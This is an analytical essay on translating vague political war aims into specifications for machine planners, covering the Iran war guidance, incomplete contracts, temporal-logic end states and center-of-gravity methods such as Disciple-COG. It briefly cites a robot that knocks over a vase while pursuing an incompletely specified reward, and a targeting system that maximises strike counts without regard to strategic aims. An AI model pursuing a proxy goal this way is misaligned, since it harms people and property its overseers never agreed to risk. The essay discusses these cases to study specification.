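Some leaders are vague because they haven't decided what they want to achieve. Janine Davidson, a former Pentagon official responsible for military plans, described the problem in *Civil-Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making* (2013). Officers learn that planning starts with clear guidance, preferably including an end state. Presidents expect to see a range of options, with their costs and risks, before they commit to an aim. As a result, each side waits for the other and thinks the other isn't doing its job.

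The presidents have a reasonable case for leaving their guidance vague. Lindblom argued that people can't rank their values in the abstract, and that they discover what they prefer by choosing between actual policies. Most people couldn't say how many casualties reopening a strait is worth, but they may know which of two plans they would approve.

In *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000), the political scientist Richard Betts considered harsher doubts, including that leaders don't understand their own motives and deceive themselves about what they are trying to do. He concluded that strategy is possible but much harder than its practitioners assume. He also observed that politicians tend to confuse strategy with the objective, while soldiers tend to confuse it with operations. If both do this, nobody works on the causal step that Meiser found missing from Lykke's model.

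Cooper's assignment could help with Davidson's problem, because a staff that drafts several versions of victory gives a president something to react to. Danielle Seitz, a former strategy analyst for the Joint Chiefs, was more critical, telling CNN that Cooper seemed to be trying to "read tea leaves". Her reading is more accurate if the theories stay at Central Command as a forecast than if they go to the White House for a decision.

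### Deliberate vagueness and carelessness

Deliberate and careless vagueness can produce the same sentence. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether anyone knows what is missing and has the job of filling it in later. A leader who is deliberately vague will also usually keep to the same words, because other people have agreed to them, while careless guidance tends to vary with the speaker.

By that standard, the record on Iran is mixed. The White House kept its four points nearly word for word from March to April, which suggests some discipline. Hegseth's refusal to give a timeline also looks deliberate. But it is hard to see a strategic reason for including roadside bombs in one list and not in another. By 5 March, Kellman and Amiri (2026) of the Associated Press had already listed nuclear weapons, missiles, proxies, the ruling theocracy and Israel among the administration's shifting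 reasons for the war.

The process for resolving gaps in the guidance was apparently weak too. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the process meant to combine the departments' advice before a president decides on war as "present in form but absent in function". The Middle East Institute finds the responsible bureaucracy sparse and sees little evidence that the White House is fully using it. These are outside critics, and the officials CNN cites are anonymous, so a better process may have existed out of public view. Still, the question of what would end the war seems to have been neglected, because the commander responsible for fighting it was asking his own staff.

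### One sentence, many specifications

Reasonable readers could turn the same vague guidance into different specifications for a machine planner. The vagueness is harmless if every specification leads to the same plan, but if the plans differ, whoever chooses the specification has decided what the war is for.

Vague guidance may have done no harm in the opening strikes in Iran, because several aims called for them. But those aims soon require different campaigns. Just Security points out that a campaign to deny Iran nuclear weapons should concentrate on its enriched uranium and nuclear facilities, while a campaign for regime change should concentrate on the system of government. A program that applies one interpretation of the guidance without flagging the choice settles a dispute between the president and the vice president.

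Averaging over the readings doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a program considers two readings of the guidance, "destroy the missiles" and "replace the government", and scores two plans by how well each would satisfy them. The scores are again invented:

| Plan | "Destroy the missiles" | "Replace the government" |
|---|---|---|
| Air raids | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Invasion | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If the program assigns equal probability to each reading of what the president meant, raids average 0.50 and invasion 0.55, so it recommends an invasion. If it gives the missile reading a probability of 60 percent, raids average 0.58 and invasion 0.54, so it recommends raids. A small change in a guess about the president's intent is enough to switch the recommendation. The table also assumes that full success is worth the same on either reading, and only a political leader can say whether that is true.

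When nobody supplies the aim, a program will work on whatever goal it has. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform, and 13,000 within a month. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that such targeting systems mainly serve to generate as many valuable targets as possible and don't address whether more strikes lead to strategic success. Maven didn't set a war aim, but the number of targets was easy to measure, and Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with winning.

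### Incomplete contracts

Commercial lawyers face a similar problem. No contract covers everything, because the parties can't foresee every event, writing more clauses costs money, and a court can't verify some of the things that matter. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argue that the goals people give to AI systems are bound to be incomplete in the same way.

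In one of their examples, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path, just as the travel program left the passport in the drawer. A human worker with the same written contract walks around the vase, because law, custom and ordinary decency fill in what the contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that machines will need a similar way to draw on rules outside their stated goals.

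Economists have also asked who should decide matters that a contract doesn't cover. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in a 1986 paper on ownership, called this power the residual right of control and argued that owning something means holding that right. Herbert Simon had already treated employment this way in 1951. An employer who doesn't yet know which task will be needed pays a worker to accept any order within an agreed range, and picks the task later. This suits both if the worker doesn't much mind which task it is.

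Military command is closer to Simon's arrangement than to a sale. The president leaves gaps in the guidance, lets subordinates fill the small ones, and keeps the right to fill the rest. A specification could copy this by naming who may answer each open question. The program would fill a gap itself only by choosing from options the leader had approved, such as two airfields.

The comparison with contracts has limits, because a court can settle a contract dispute after the event but can't undo an invasion. The staff drawing up the approved range also have to know which choices the president doesn't mind about, and that may be as vague as the aim itself.

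### The case for forced precision

Many strategists regard vague guidance as a failure of duty. Clausewitz wrote that nobody in his senses should start a war without being clear about what he means to achieve and how he means to fight. In 1984 Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, made clearly defined political and military objectives one of his tests for sending American troops into combat. Just Security applies the same standard to Iran, arguing that before operational planning begins, leaders must state the political condition they want, meaning the change in the adversary's behavior and not a list of targets.

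This argument is partly moral. Nieberg and Slayton counted 18 American service members dead by mid-September, in a war whose full mission statement the public can't read. The argument is also practical, because writing down an aim exposes its assumptions. Just Security lists several that proved wrong in Iran, including that killing the supreme leader would destabilize the regime and that Iran would leave the Strait of Hormuz open. A staff that had to write "a new government is in control of Tehran" as a goal test would soon have asked which action in the plan was supposed to make it true.

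Precise guidance can also do harm. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job has several parts and only some are measurable, strong rewards for the measurable parts draw effort away from the others. A president forced to be exact might limit the guidance to things that are easy to count, such as ships and launchers. An exact aim could also split a coalition that had been united enough to act.

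But most of the reasons for vagueness apply to particular audiences. Leaders may be vague with voters to avoid blame and with the enemy to hide their limits, but neither reason justifies being vague with the commander. The coalition argument is harder to dismiss, since the people who disagree may include those who would have to approve the secret document. Requiring a form also won't produce a decision that a president hasn't made.

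It is therefore sensible to ask leaders to state precisely, in private, what they have decided, and to list what they haven't, with a name and a date beside each item. A program could help with the list by working out a plan for each version of victory that Cooper's staff came up with and showing what each would require. The president would still choose among them.

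## End states as goals a program can test

Once a president has chosen a version of victory, the staff has to write it down, usually as an end state. Of all the military constructs this looks the easiest to give to a program, because officers already write it as a set of conditions. A programmer would turn each condition into a predicate, a statement that is either true or false in a given state of the world, and join the predicates with "and" to get a goal test for the current state $s$:

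$$E(s) = p_1(s) \land p_2(s) \land \dots \land p_n(s)$$

### Writing the predicates

Suppose a government goes to war to obtain "a secure and stable neighbor". A first attempt at the predicates might be:

- $p_1$: only the neighbor's own forces control territory there.
- $p_2$: nobody has launched an attack from its territory in the past 12 months.
- $p_3$: its government took office under its own constitution.
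- $p_4$: political violence has killed fewer than 500 people there in the past 12 months.

A computer with decent reports could check all four predicates, but the staff made several choices for the leader in writing them. "Secure" can mean that the neighbor is safe from attack or that it threatens nobody, and the two meanings suggest opposite policies on the size of its army. The staff chose the second meaning, and also picked the figures of 500 deaths and 12 months. A police state could satisfy all four predicates, and a democracy might fail because of one violent election, so a leader who objects to police states needs a fifth predicate.

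Adding conditions to capture what the leader meant also makes a staff more likely to miss success. Suppose the neighbor meets all ten conditions on a list, and the report on each has an independent 95 percent chance of being right. All ten reports will come back "true" only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent, of the time.

Reilly (2012) gives a fuller example in *Operational Design*, in which one invented country, Vulpecula, threatens another, Auriga. The national end state includes restoring "international peace and security" in the region. Reilly turns this into termination criteria, the standards that leaders approve for ending an operation. Auriga's prewar borders must be intact, and aid and evacuations must continue uninterrupted by armed attacks. Vulpecula must be unable to mount offensive operations and must no longer have weapons of mass destruction or the means to make or use them.

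A programmer could start work from that list. A map would be enough to check the borders. Checking "without interruption" would require a record of the preceding weeks, and checking "unable" would require a model of Vulpecula's forces and how fast it could rebuild them, because the word refers to what Vulpecula could do next. Reilly points out a similar difficulty with "halt enemy forces", which may mean stopping them where they are or leaving them too weak to attack again.

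### Reached once or kept for good

The formula for $E(s)$ describes a single moment, but political aims usually concern a stretch of time. Temporal logic has a notation for this. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced it to his field in 1977 as a way to reason about programs that are meant to run indefinitely, such as operating systems. Three of its forms cover most war aims:

- $F\,p$ means that $p$ is true at some moment, now or later.
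- $G\,p$ means that $p$ is true now and at every later moment.
- $F\,G\,p$ means that from some moment on, $p$ stays true for good.

One of Reilly's historical cases has all three. When the Mongols invaded Vietnam in 1287, the Vietnamese wanted their regime to survive and the Mongols to withdraw. Survival has the form $G\,p$, since losing the regime even once would be a failure. The Vietnamese also needed the Mongols to leave and never come back, which has the form $F\,G\,p$. A single withdrawal, $F\,p$, wasn't enough, because the Mongols had already invaded and left twice, in 1258 and 1285. The lasting withdrawal came in 1288, when the Vietnamese trapped the retreating Mongol fleet on iron-tipped poles in the Bach Dang River. They couldn't have known then that it would last, because Kublai Khan went on preparing another invasion until he died in 1294.

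| Form | In Vietnam | What a finite record can establish |
|---|---|---|
| $F\,p$ | The Mongols leave | That it is true, but never that it is false |
| $G\,p$ | The regime always survives | That it is false, but never that it is true |
| $F\,G\,p$ | The Mongols leave and never return | Neither |

The last row follows from the definition, because a peace could break next year no matter how long it has lasted, and a permanent one could start tomorrow even after many failures.

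Most political end states have this third form, because few governments would go to war to make a neighbor only briefly stable. NATO's planners are supposed to describe a "favourable, self-regulating situation", which adds the requirement that the condition last without the alliance maintaining it. $F\,G\,p$ doesn't express that requirement, since it would also be true of a country that foreign troops kept quiet by occupying it forever. A specification for NATO's version would have to require that $p$ stay true in every likely future in which the alliance does nothing more.

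Plans tend to replace the lasting condition with one that a force can reach once. Reilly lists four aims that President George H. W. Bush set in August 1990, three days after Iraq invaded Kuwait: Iraq's withdrawal, the return of Kuwait's legitimate government, the security and stability of Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf states, and the safety of Americans abroad. The last two need continuing effort. Reilly's list for 15 January 1991, just before the air war, replaces them with the destruction of Iraq's offensive forces and of its ability to make and use weapons of mass destruction. A force could do everything on the January list once and report it as done. Bush's directive of the same date still named the security and stability of the Gulf as a purpose of the war. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait by the end of February, and American and British aircraft then patrolled Iraqi skies until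 2003.

The simplest kind of planning program makes this substitution automatically, because its model contains nobody who could undo the result. $F\,p$ and $F\,G\,p$ therefore become the same goal.

A time limit makes a goal such as "never acquires a nuclear weapon" testable. Inspectors could confirm "no enrichment for 20 years," although only after the 20 years had passed. The length is then a political question, which the word "never" doesn't settle. At talks in Islamabad this spring, the United States proposed a 20-year pause in Iranian uranium enrichment and Iran insisted on five years, according to Small Wars Journal's *War Without a Theory of Victory* (2026).

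Evidence that a peace will last also builds up slowly. If a fragile country has a 10 percent chance of relapsing into war each year and a solid one has a 1 percent chance, the probability of five years without war is $0.9^5$, or 59 percent, in the fragile country and 95 percent in the solid one. Five years of peace are therefore weak evidence that a country is solid. Twenty years are much better evidence, because the probabilities are then 12 and 82 percent, but few governments will wait that long.

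### Politics after the end state

A better notation only partly answers the critics who think the idea of a final condition is mistaken. The most radical of them is Everett Dolman, who has taught strategy to American Air Force officers. In *Pure Strategy* (2005), he argues that the concept of strategic victory "must be summarily discarded". Battles and campaigns have winners and losers, but the dealings between states go on afterward. In his view, the strategist's job is to influence those dealings so that they continue "on favorable terms".

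Cordesman (2016), in *The “End State” Fallacy*, concluded from the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya, Yemen and Syria that the United States could not control the end state of such wars, and that agreements to stop the fighting almost never shape what follows.

$F\,G\,p$ deals with part of this. A ceasefire alone doesn't satisfy it, so a program with a realistic model of the other actors would have to plan for what they do afterward. But the formula still needs a fixed $p$, and what counts as "favorable terms" can change. Terms that suited a government in 2005 may not suit it 20 years later, when it has different allies and rivals. The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart described the goal of war as "a better state of peace" (quoted in Tira's 2010 *In Search of the Holy Grail*). To use that goal, a program would need a ranking of outcomes as well as a test, because "better" compares two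 situations.

American joint concepts have moved somewhat closer to the critics' view since 2018. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Concept for Integrated Campaigning* (2018) warns that at the strategic level, "military end state" and "termination criteria" imply an "unrealistically fixed political environment". The Joint Chiefs use "military end state" only for a specific operation. They call the realization of a policy's aims a "sustainable outcome" and deliberate efforts to sustain it "perpetuation". They also define campaigning as working toward the "achievement and maintenance" of policy aims, which is close in meaning to $F\,G\,p$.

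The Strategy Bridge's *Beyond Joint* traces this line of thought through a doctrine note the next year to the Joint Concept for Competing, signed in February 2023. Small Wars Journal's *Joint Concept For Competing* (2023) lists as a key point that strategic competition is "an enduring condition to be managed, not a problem to be solved". General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, introduced the concept by quoting Henry Kissinger: "The goal is less victory than persistent strategic progress" (reproduced in CSIS's *The U.S. Joint Chiefs New Strategy Paper on Joint Concept for Competing*).

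Competition without an end state can still be formalized. The 2018 concept offers leaders several levels of ambition toward a rival short of war. To "counter" a rival is to keep one's relative position and allow the rival no further gains, which translates to $G\,p$. To "contest" is to get the best outcome that limited resources allow, while accepting that the rival may gain ground, which translates to a score to maximize rather than a condition to test. A directive to "compete with China" doesn't specify which of these the president wants, and a program would need that specified.

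Planning doctrine has changed less than the concepts, which are mainly meant to guide the development of future forces. NATO's 2026 text still lists the desired end state first among its design concepts, and Mockel's slides for the Joint Staff course still end at a "desired state".

### The gap between military and political success

Kendrick (2018), in *Vice Versa*, calls the military end state "contrived". Kendrick reads American doctrine as assuming that reaching the end state will always lead to a favorable political situation, without making clear how. Commanders also come to expect another organization to take over from them, which Kendrick considers unrealistic. A general can then report success while the political aim fails, and blame the diplomats, who can in turn blame the general for the situation they inherited.

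Formal notation is quite useful against this. Let $M$ be the military end state and $P$ the political aim. A plan that stops at $M$ relies on the claim that $M$ leads to $P$. Usually the most that anyone could defend is

$$M \land C \Rightarrow P$$

where $C$ stands for what police, diplomats, aid agencies and the local government have to do. If the army's goal test contains only $M$, it passes whether or not anybody does $C$. A program that has to derive $P$ from the plan would fail at this step, and the staff would have to write $C$ down and put a department's name next to it.

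That department may still lack the people or the money. The Joint Chiefs advise commanders to assume that resources will shrink and attention will fade once the fighting subsides, just when $C$ is supposed to begin. Kendrick would keep the military end state for single operations, where it is "a good servant", and let policymakers judge when a whole campaign has done enough. This seems right, as long as nobody reports an operation's success as the policy's success.

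### Fixing the end too early

*The End of End State* (Davis, 2016) quotes the statement that opened American joint planning doctrine, that planning "begins with the end state in mind". Davis, who teaches at the Army's Command and General Staff College, sees a clash of cultures in it, because political decisions require flexibility while military planners try to "plan away" ambiguity. Davis wants the military to change its vocabulary and planning process, much of which it took from tactics. Kendrick, like Davidson, thinks civilian leaders seldom know at the start what future they want.

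Afghanistan shows how quickly an early version can go out of date. As Reilly recounts, President George W. Bush told Congress on 20 September 2001 that he wanted the terrorist camps destroyed, al-Qaeda's leaders captured and terrorist activity in the country stopped. On 7 October, the day of the first strikes, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld gave a longer list that included destroying the Taliban's military so that its Afghan opponents could succeed. In 17 days the aim had grown from closing down a terrorist group to helping one side win a civil war.

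NATO advises articulating the end state well before committing forces, then having commanders keep checking whether it is still valid and attainable. The checking is harder to automate. Writing the end state in more exact notation doesn't supply knowledge that nobody has yet, and it may make an early mistake last longer. Human planners working from the September list would have heard Rumsfeld's news conference and changed their plans, but a program would keep pursuing the list until someone edited it.

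A programmer can write a conditional goal, such as "if the Taliban hand over al-Qaeda's leaders, then $p$, otherwise $q$", but only for foreseen turning points. For unforeseen ones, the specification needs a review procedure. The Joint Chiefs list events that should make a staff reconsider a campaign, including new policy guidance, a failed assumption and unexpected success. A program could watch for some of these and return the question to whoever has the authority to change the goal. It shouldn't treat every gap in the goal as an oversight, since leaders leave some gaps on purpose.

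### The case for stating an end

In the Hoover Institution's *Think Before You Act* (2016), the defense scholar Kori Schake and Jim Mattis, a retired Marine general who became defense secretary a few months later, defended the traditional view that every campaign should start with a "clearly defined political end state". According to PolicyEd's *Think Before You Act*, this lets planners set priorities and coordinate resources, and lets allies commit forces with some confidence that the goal is achievable. Schake and Mattis concede that no military action goes exactly to plan, but think a known goal makes it easier to adapt.

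The Iran war has strengthened the case for this view. Joe Funderburke, a former director of strategic planning at the National Security Council, argues in Small Wars Journal that the United States entered the war without a defined political end state, and that its negotiators then lacked clear priorities and red lines. He wants the government to specify the nuclear posture, verification and regional behavior it would accept from Iran. War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, draws a similar lesson from Vietnam, where American forces lost no major battles but had no defined and feasible outcome to work toward. On this account, a state can know when to end a conflict only if it has identified its political objectives.

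The defenders are plainly right that directing effort requires a goal. Without a goal or a score, a program has no basis for choosing one action over another, and a staff can't say which of two tasks should get the aircraft.

Deciding when to stop is harder, because a correct statement of the aim doesn't settle it. No record can confirm $F\,G\,p$, so a program that waited for proof would keep the troops in place forever. The specification therefore needs a separate stopping rule, such as "hand over once $p$ has held for 24 months, and return if it fails within five years". Once the aim and the stopping rule are separated, Dolman and Mattis disagree less than they seem to, because a government can accept that its rivalry with a neighbor will never end and still set conditions for bringing its soldiers home.

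The stopping rule can mislead too. Twenty-four quiet months with 50,000 foreign troops in the country are weak evidence that the peace would last without them. The direct test of a "self-regulating" peace is to withdraw the troops and see whether it holds, preferably one province at a time so that a failure stays small. NATO handed over security in Afghanistan in five stages between 2011 and 2013, but American air support and advisers stayed on. The Afghan government didn't have to manage without them until 2021, when it lost them in every province at once.

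## The center of gravity and attempts to compute it

To work out what a force should attack to bring about an end state, Western staffs usually start by looking for the enemy's center of gravity, or main source of power. Officers have written procedures for finding it that look almost mechanical, and in the early 2000s researchers built a program that learned the analysis from officers at the Army War College.

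### What Clausewitz meant

Clausewitz borrowed the term "center of gravity" from physics, apparently after hearing lectures by Paul Erman, a physicist who taught at the war college Clausewitz directed. An object's center of gravity is the point where its weight balances, and a push there can topple it. Clausewitz thought armies and states had something similar. For Frederick the Great, it was his army. In a country torn by factions, it is mainly the capital; in an alliance, the shared interest; and in a popular uprising, the leaders and public opinion.

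Many English readers know the idea from Michael Howard and Peter Paret's 1976 translation of *On War*, which calls the center of gravity "the hub of all power and movement, on which everything depends". American doctrine writers later redefined the hub as a source of power. Echevarria, in *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity* (2003), checked the German and found that Clausewitz never used the word for "source" in this connection. Echevarria prefers "focal point", meaning whatever holds the enemy's forces together and gives them direction. It need not be where the strength is, just as a boomerang's center of gravity lies in the empty space between its arms.

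One of Clausewitz's cases supports this reading. In February 1814 Napoleon beat a Prussian army under Blücher, then turned on the Austrians under Schwarzenberg, and destroyed neither. Clausewitz thought Napoleon should have kept attacking Blücher. Blücher had fewer men, but he was the more enterprising commander and pulled the Austrians along with him, so the Austrians would have withdrawn if Napoleon had destroyed his army. A program that ranked the two armies by size would have picked Schwarzenberg's as the target.

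Joe Strange, who taught at the Marine Corps War College, had already defended the other reading. His *Centers of Gravity & Critical Vulnerabilities* (1996) defines centers of gravity as "primary sources of moral or physical strength, power and resistance". He could answer the Blücher example by saying that an enterprising commander is a source of moral strength. This works, but it makes the definition very broad.

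Echevarria sets two conditions for using the center of gravity concept. First, the enemy's parts must be connected closely enough that a blow to one affects the rest. Germany in the First World War had to look for two centers, one Anglo-French and one Russian, because its enemies were not connected closely enough to share one. Second, the war must aim at the enemy's complete defeat, since a blow at the center of gravity is meant to make the whole enemy collapse. In a limited war, that collapse may conflict with what the political leaders want.

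The second condition matters a great deal for a program working from political guidance. If a staff names the regime as Iran's center of gravity and the program directs effort against it, the program is planning to overthrow a government that the White House's four stated aims would have left in place.

The two readings would also need different software. A program using Strange's definition could score each part of the enemy for strength, while one using Echevarria's would need to model how the parts hold together, predict what happens to the rest when one part fails, and be able to report that no center exists.

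### How the services widened the term

Each American service adapted the term to its own way of fighting. *Center of Gravity* (Fowler, 2002), an Army officer's study at the War College, compared the services' manuals.

| Manual | What could count as a center of gravity |
|---|---|
| Army, 1986 | A command center, a supply line, even the boundary between two enemy formations |
| Marine Corps, 1989 | A critical vulnerability, and explicitly not a source of strength |
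| Navy, 1994 | One thing the enemy must have, such as a long supply line |
| Air Force, 2000 | Several sets of targets, including command networks, industry and power plants |

The Marines reversed their definition in 1997. Fowler blames the joint definition's vagueness on the approval process, in which every service has to accept joint doctrine before the Joint Chiefs publish it. The 1993 joint definition allowed a center of gravity to be a "characteristic, capability, or location". Fowler objects that a capability is something a center of gravity has, so it can't also be one.

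These differences affected the planning of the 1991 Gulf War. *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity Legacy* (Echevarria, 2012) recounts that General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, saw three centers of gravity: Saddam Hussein, the Republican Guard (Iraq's best troops) and Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities. His air commander, General Charles Horner, had twelve, which were really sets of targets such as railroads, airfields and ports. Joe Purvis, who led a team planning the ground campaign, later admitted that the staff had concentrated more on identifying the center of gravity than on deciding what to do about it.

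*Can Clausewitz's "Center of Gravity" Survive the Digital Age?* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Joint Chiefs gave the center of gravity twelve characteristics in 2020. Among the vaguer ones, a center "may be transitory in nature" and can shift between phases. A programmer can use a characteristic as a test only if it excludes some candidates, and one that a center only "may" have excludes none. Another characteristic, that a center exists at each level of warfare, is a claim about wars, and Echevarria disputes it.

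Without a usable test for identifying the center of gravity, staffs settle the matter by arguing. Two officers quoted by Echevarria reported that planning teams could spend hours or days on the question, and that the "strongest personality" usually won. Mitchell adds that planners often pick a center of gravity and then ignore it when they write the plan.

### Strange's chain

Strange wanted to separate the enemy's strength from the weak points through which someone could attack it. His method has four parts, and he assigns each a part of speech:

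- The center of gravity is a noun, the person or force that offers resistance.
- A critical capability is a verb, the thing it can do that would stop the other side's mission.
- Critical requirements are the conditions and resources it needs in order to do that.
- Critical vulnerabilities are the requirements that an attacker can get at, with decisive results and preferably at low cost.

If $k$ is the critical capability and $R(k)$ the set of its requirements, the vulnerabilities are

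$$V = \{\, r \in R(k) : r \text{ is exposed, and losing it would be decisive} \,\}$$

Strange's worked example is the raid on Dieppe in August 1942, when mostly Canadian troops landed on a defended French beach. One German center of gravity was the group of defenders on the headlands above the beach. Their critical capability was raking the main beach with fire from the side. For that they needed warning of the attack, wire to hold the assault troops on the beach, clear fields of fire, plenty of ammunition and no threat from behind. An attacker can see from this list the value of landing on the flanks and taking the headlands from the rear, which the raid's planners intended to do.

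The noun and verb rule is easy to automate, and it would catch real mistakes. *3-17 COG Example*, a lesson from Strange's own institution, Marine Corps University, lists Iraq's mass media as a critical capability of Saddam Hussein. Mass media are things, so by Strange's rule they belong among the requirements, and the capability is to communicate with the Iraqi people. *Let's Fix or Kill the Center of Gravity Concept* (Eikmeier, 2016) found the same error in the 2011 edition of the joint planning manual, where an example gave "integrated air defense system" as the critical capability of an armored corps. The requirements listed below it were those of the air defense system, not the corps.

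A planner can use the rule to check the form of an analysis, but not to choose the center of gravity. The chain has to start from a candidate, and Strange's only guidance for finding one is to ask why we are afraid of this particular force. Two planners who fear different forces can therefore choose different centers of gravity and each complete a chain that satisfies the rule.

### Eikmeier's test

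Dale Eikmeier tried to supply the missing step, using the same three terms as Lykke's model of strategy. The analyst asks what the enemy's objective is (the end), how the enemy could achieve it (the way), and what has the capability to do that. This last item is the center of gravity, which Eikmeier describes as "the primary entity that inherently possesses the critical capabilities to achieve the objective".

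A second check distinguishes the center of gravity, which performs the critical action, from its requirements, which it uses or consumes in doing so. On a railroad that exists to move freight, the locomotive is the center because it does the moving. Track, fuel and signals are requirements, no matter how much the railroad needs them.

Eikmeier also rules out moral centers of gravity, such as public opinion or a just cause, because they can't act and nobody can target them directly. He points out that police say they target speeding but actually stop speeders. This restriction makes the concept far easier to program, but it also excludes two of Clausewitz's examples, the common interest of an alliance and the public opinion behind an uprising. Eikmeier accepts this because he thinks planners should judge the concept by its usefulness. *After the Divorce* (2014) had already proposed separating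 it from Clausewitz altogether.

### Both procedures on the Gulf War

Samal (2026), in *Centre of Gravity Analysis*, a guide for Indian officers, applies both methods to Iraq in 1991.

| | Strange's chain | Eikmeier's test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Iraq's most capable reserve force | Iraq's objective of keeping Kuwait |
| Critical capability | Counterattack quickly; strike the coalition's reserves and supplies | Block or defeat the coalition's offensive |
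| Center of gravity | Republican Guard | Republican Guard |
| Vulnerabilities | Command centralized in Baghdad, few bridges, forward supply sites, weak night fighting | Command posts, key bridges, forward fuel stores, air defense radars |

The two methods agree on the center and on most of the vulnerabilities. Using Eikmeier's method, Samal rejects each of the other candidates. Iraq's political leaders set the strategy but used the army to fight. The air defenses protected the ground forces, and the supply network fed them, but neither could stop an armored advance.

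The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person did both analyses, 35 years after the war. For simplicity, Samal also limits the exercise to one center at the operational level and leaves out Iraq's air defenses, a possible center for the air campaign. Strange himself gave a different answer in 1996, when he treated both Saddam Hussein and the Republican Guard as centers of gravity. Saddam fails Eikmeier's test at the operational level. Milan Vego of the Naval War College offers a third method, which keeps both answers by giving each level of war its own center. In Samal's version, the regime is the strategic center and the Guard is the operational one.

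Eikmeier's test also depends on a guess about how the enemy means to succeed. Iraq tried to keep Kuwait partly by breaking up the coalition. It fired about 40 Scud missiles at Israel, hoping that Israel would join the war and the Arab states would then leave the coalition. If that was the critical way, the center of gravity under the test is the missile units that carried it out, instead of the Republican Guard, even though Iraq's end is the same. A program could apply the test in a fraction of a second once someone had entered the enemy's objective and chosen way, but nearly all of the judgment goes into deciding what to enter.

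### Disciple-COG

A team at George Mason University led by the computer scientist Gheorghe Tecuci tried to capture that judgment by letting officers teach it to a program. Engineers had usually built expert systems by interviewing specialists and writing the rules themselves, but Tecuci's team wanted the specialists to do most of this work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored the project from 2000 to 2003, and the Army War College used the program, Disciple-COG, in two courses from 2001. *Development and Deployment of a Disciple Agent for Center of Gravity Analysis* (Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues, 2002) presented it as a combination of artificial intelligence research and practical teaching.

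An officer first describes a war by filling in forms about each side's politics, armed forces, economy, geography and goals. The program then generates candidate centers of gravity from each side's sources of power, such as its government, military, people and economy. A strong leader, for example, becomes a candidate under government. For the Korean War up to the Inchon landing in September 1950, the candidates on the United Nations side included President Truman, Congress, American industry, the will of the American people and the will of the UN, and those on the North Korean side were Kim Il Sung and his army.

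Next the program tests each candidate. In the Korean case, which Fowler reproduces, it eliminated the will of the UN as not essential, on the grounds that the United States made the most important military contribution and had both the will and the capability to fight alone to restore the prewar position. The logic is easy to follow, but the claims about will and capability are judgments about a hypothetical war in which the United States fought without the UN.

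The tests for leaders follow Strange's chain. According to the project's final report, *Collaborative Assistant for Rapid Knowledge Formation and Reasoning* (Tecuci, 2004), a leader has to be protected, stay informed, communicate, have influence, be a driving force, have support and be irreplaceable. The program checks whether the leader has the means for each of these and whether those means have weak points. A leader who lacks any of these capabilities is removed from the list.

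The program learned such checks from examples. An instructor worked through a case one step at a time, and each step had a task, a question, an answer and the smaller tasks that followed. For example, the task might be to test whether Saddam Hussein has protection, the question what protects him, and the answer his bodyguard. The next task would be to look for weaknesses in the bodyguard. The instructor then worked with the program to explain why the step was correct, and the program replaced the names with variables to make a general rule.

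One example can't show how general the rule should be, so the program keeps a broad and a narrow version of the rule's condition. In a rule about protection that Tecuci reproduces, the broad version lets any agent be the protector, while the narrow one requires a protection service. The program then tries the rule on new cases, widening the narrow version when the result is correct and tightening the broad one when it is wrong.

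### The evaluation

In the main experiment, in the spring of 2003, the program started with 432 concepts and features and 18 rules for identifying leaders as candidates, but no knowledge of how to test them. The researchers and officers added 37 more concepts and features by working through the case of Saddam Hussein. Then 13 officers split into five teams, and each team taught its own copy of the program to test for one or two of the capabilities a leader needs. Their cases were Iraq in 2003, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the war on terror.

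Training took each team an average of 5 hours and 28 minutes and added about 3.5 rules an hour. Together, the five copies gained 99 rules. An engineer then merged the copies, deleting 4 of the rules and refining 12. The teams ran the merged program on a new case, North Korea in 2003, and rated 98.15 percent of its reasoning steps correct.

That figure shows that the rules worked on a new case and still worked after the merger, which was what DARPA had paid to find out. But each team judged only the steps about the capabilities it had taught, so the experiment showed that the program agreed with its teachers, but not whether other experts would have agreed. If a team wrongly believed that a leader must be irreplaceable, it would have taught the program that belief and then marked it correct.

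Two other results have similar limits. Over three years, 38 officers took the course in which students taught the program, and 30 of them agreed that an expert could build such a program with limited help from an engineer. Their answers show how easy the program was to teach. Fowler reports that on seven historical campaigns the program halved the number of candidates and left two or three, from which an officer made the final choice. He doesn't say how anyone knew the discarded candidates were wrong. Fowler's adviser at the War College, Jerome Comello, also helped develop the program.

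The teams could have graded each other's rules, which would at least have measured agreement among experts. Testing whether the rules are right about a war is much harder. In 1991 coalition aircraft hit Iraq's command posts, bridges, supplies and Republican Guard in the same few weeks, so we can't tell from the outcome which of them held the rest together. Echevarria doubts that planners can know in advance whether they have identified the right center of gravity. He also complains that historians have studied how commanders applied the concept without testing whether it is valid.

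Disciple-COG was more useful as a teaching aid. Officers told Fowler that it saved time and gave them a methodical way to gather information. They also had to write down reasons that another officer could challenge, such as the claim that the United States would have fought alone in Korea. Tecuci admits that the experts had difficulty expressing their reasoning, even in ordinary language and with a model to follow.

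### The most damaging node

A network version of the concept seems to need less teaching. The analyst draws the enemy as a set of nodes, such as people, units and depots, and joins them with links. The center of gravity is the node whose removal does the most damage:

$$c^* = \arg\max_{v \in N} \big[\, f(N) - f(N \setminus \{v\}) \,\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of nodes and $f$ measures how well the network works with its remaining nodes. The idea is close to the 1989 Marine Corps manual's instruction to look for "the one thing which, if eliminated, will do the most decisive damage". It also fits Echevarria's reading, since a program could check whether the enemy forms one connected body before looking for a center.

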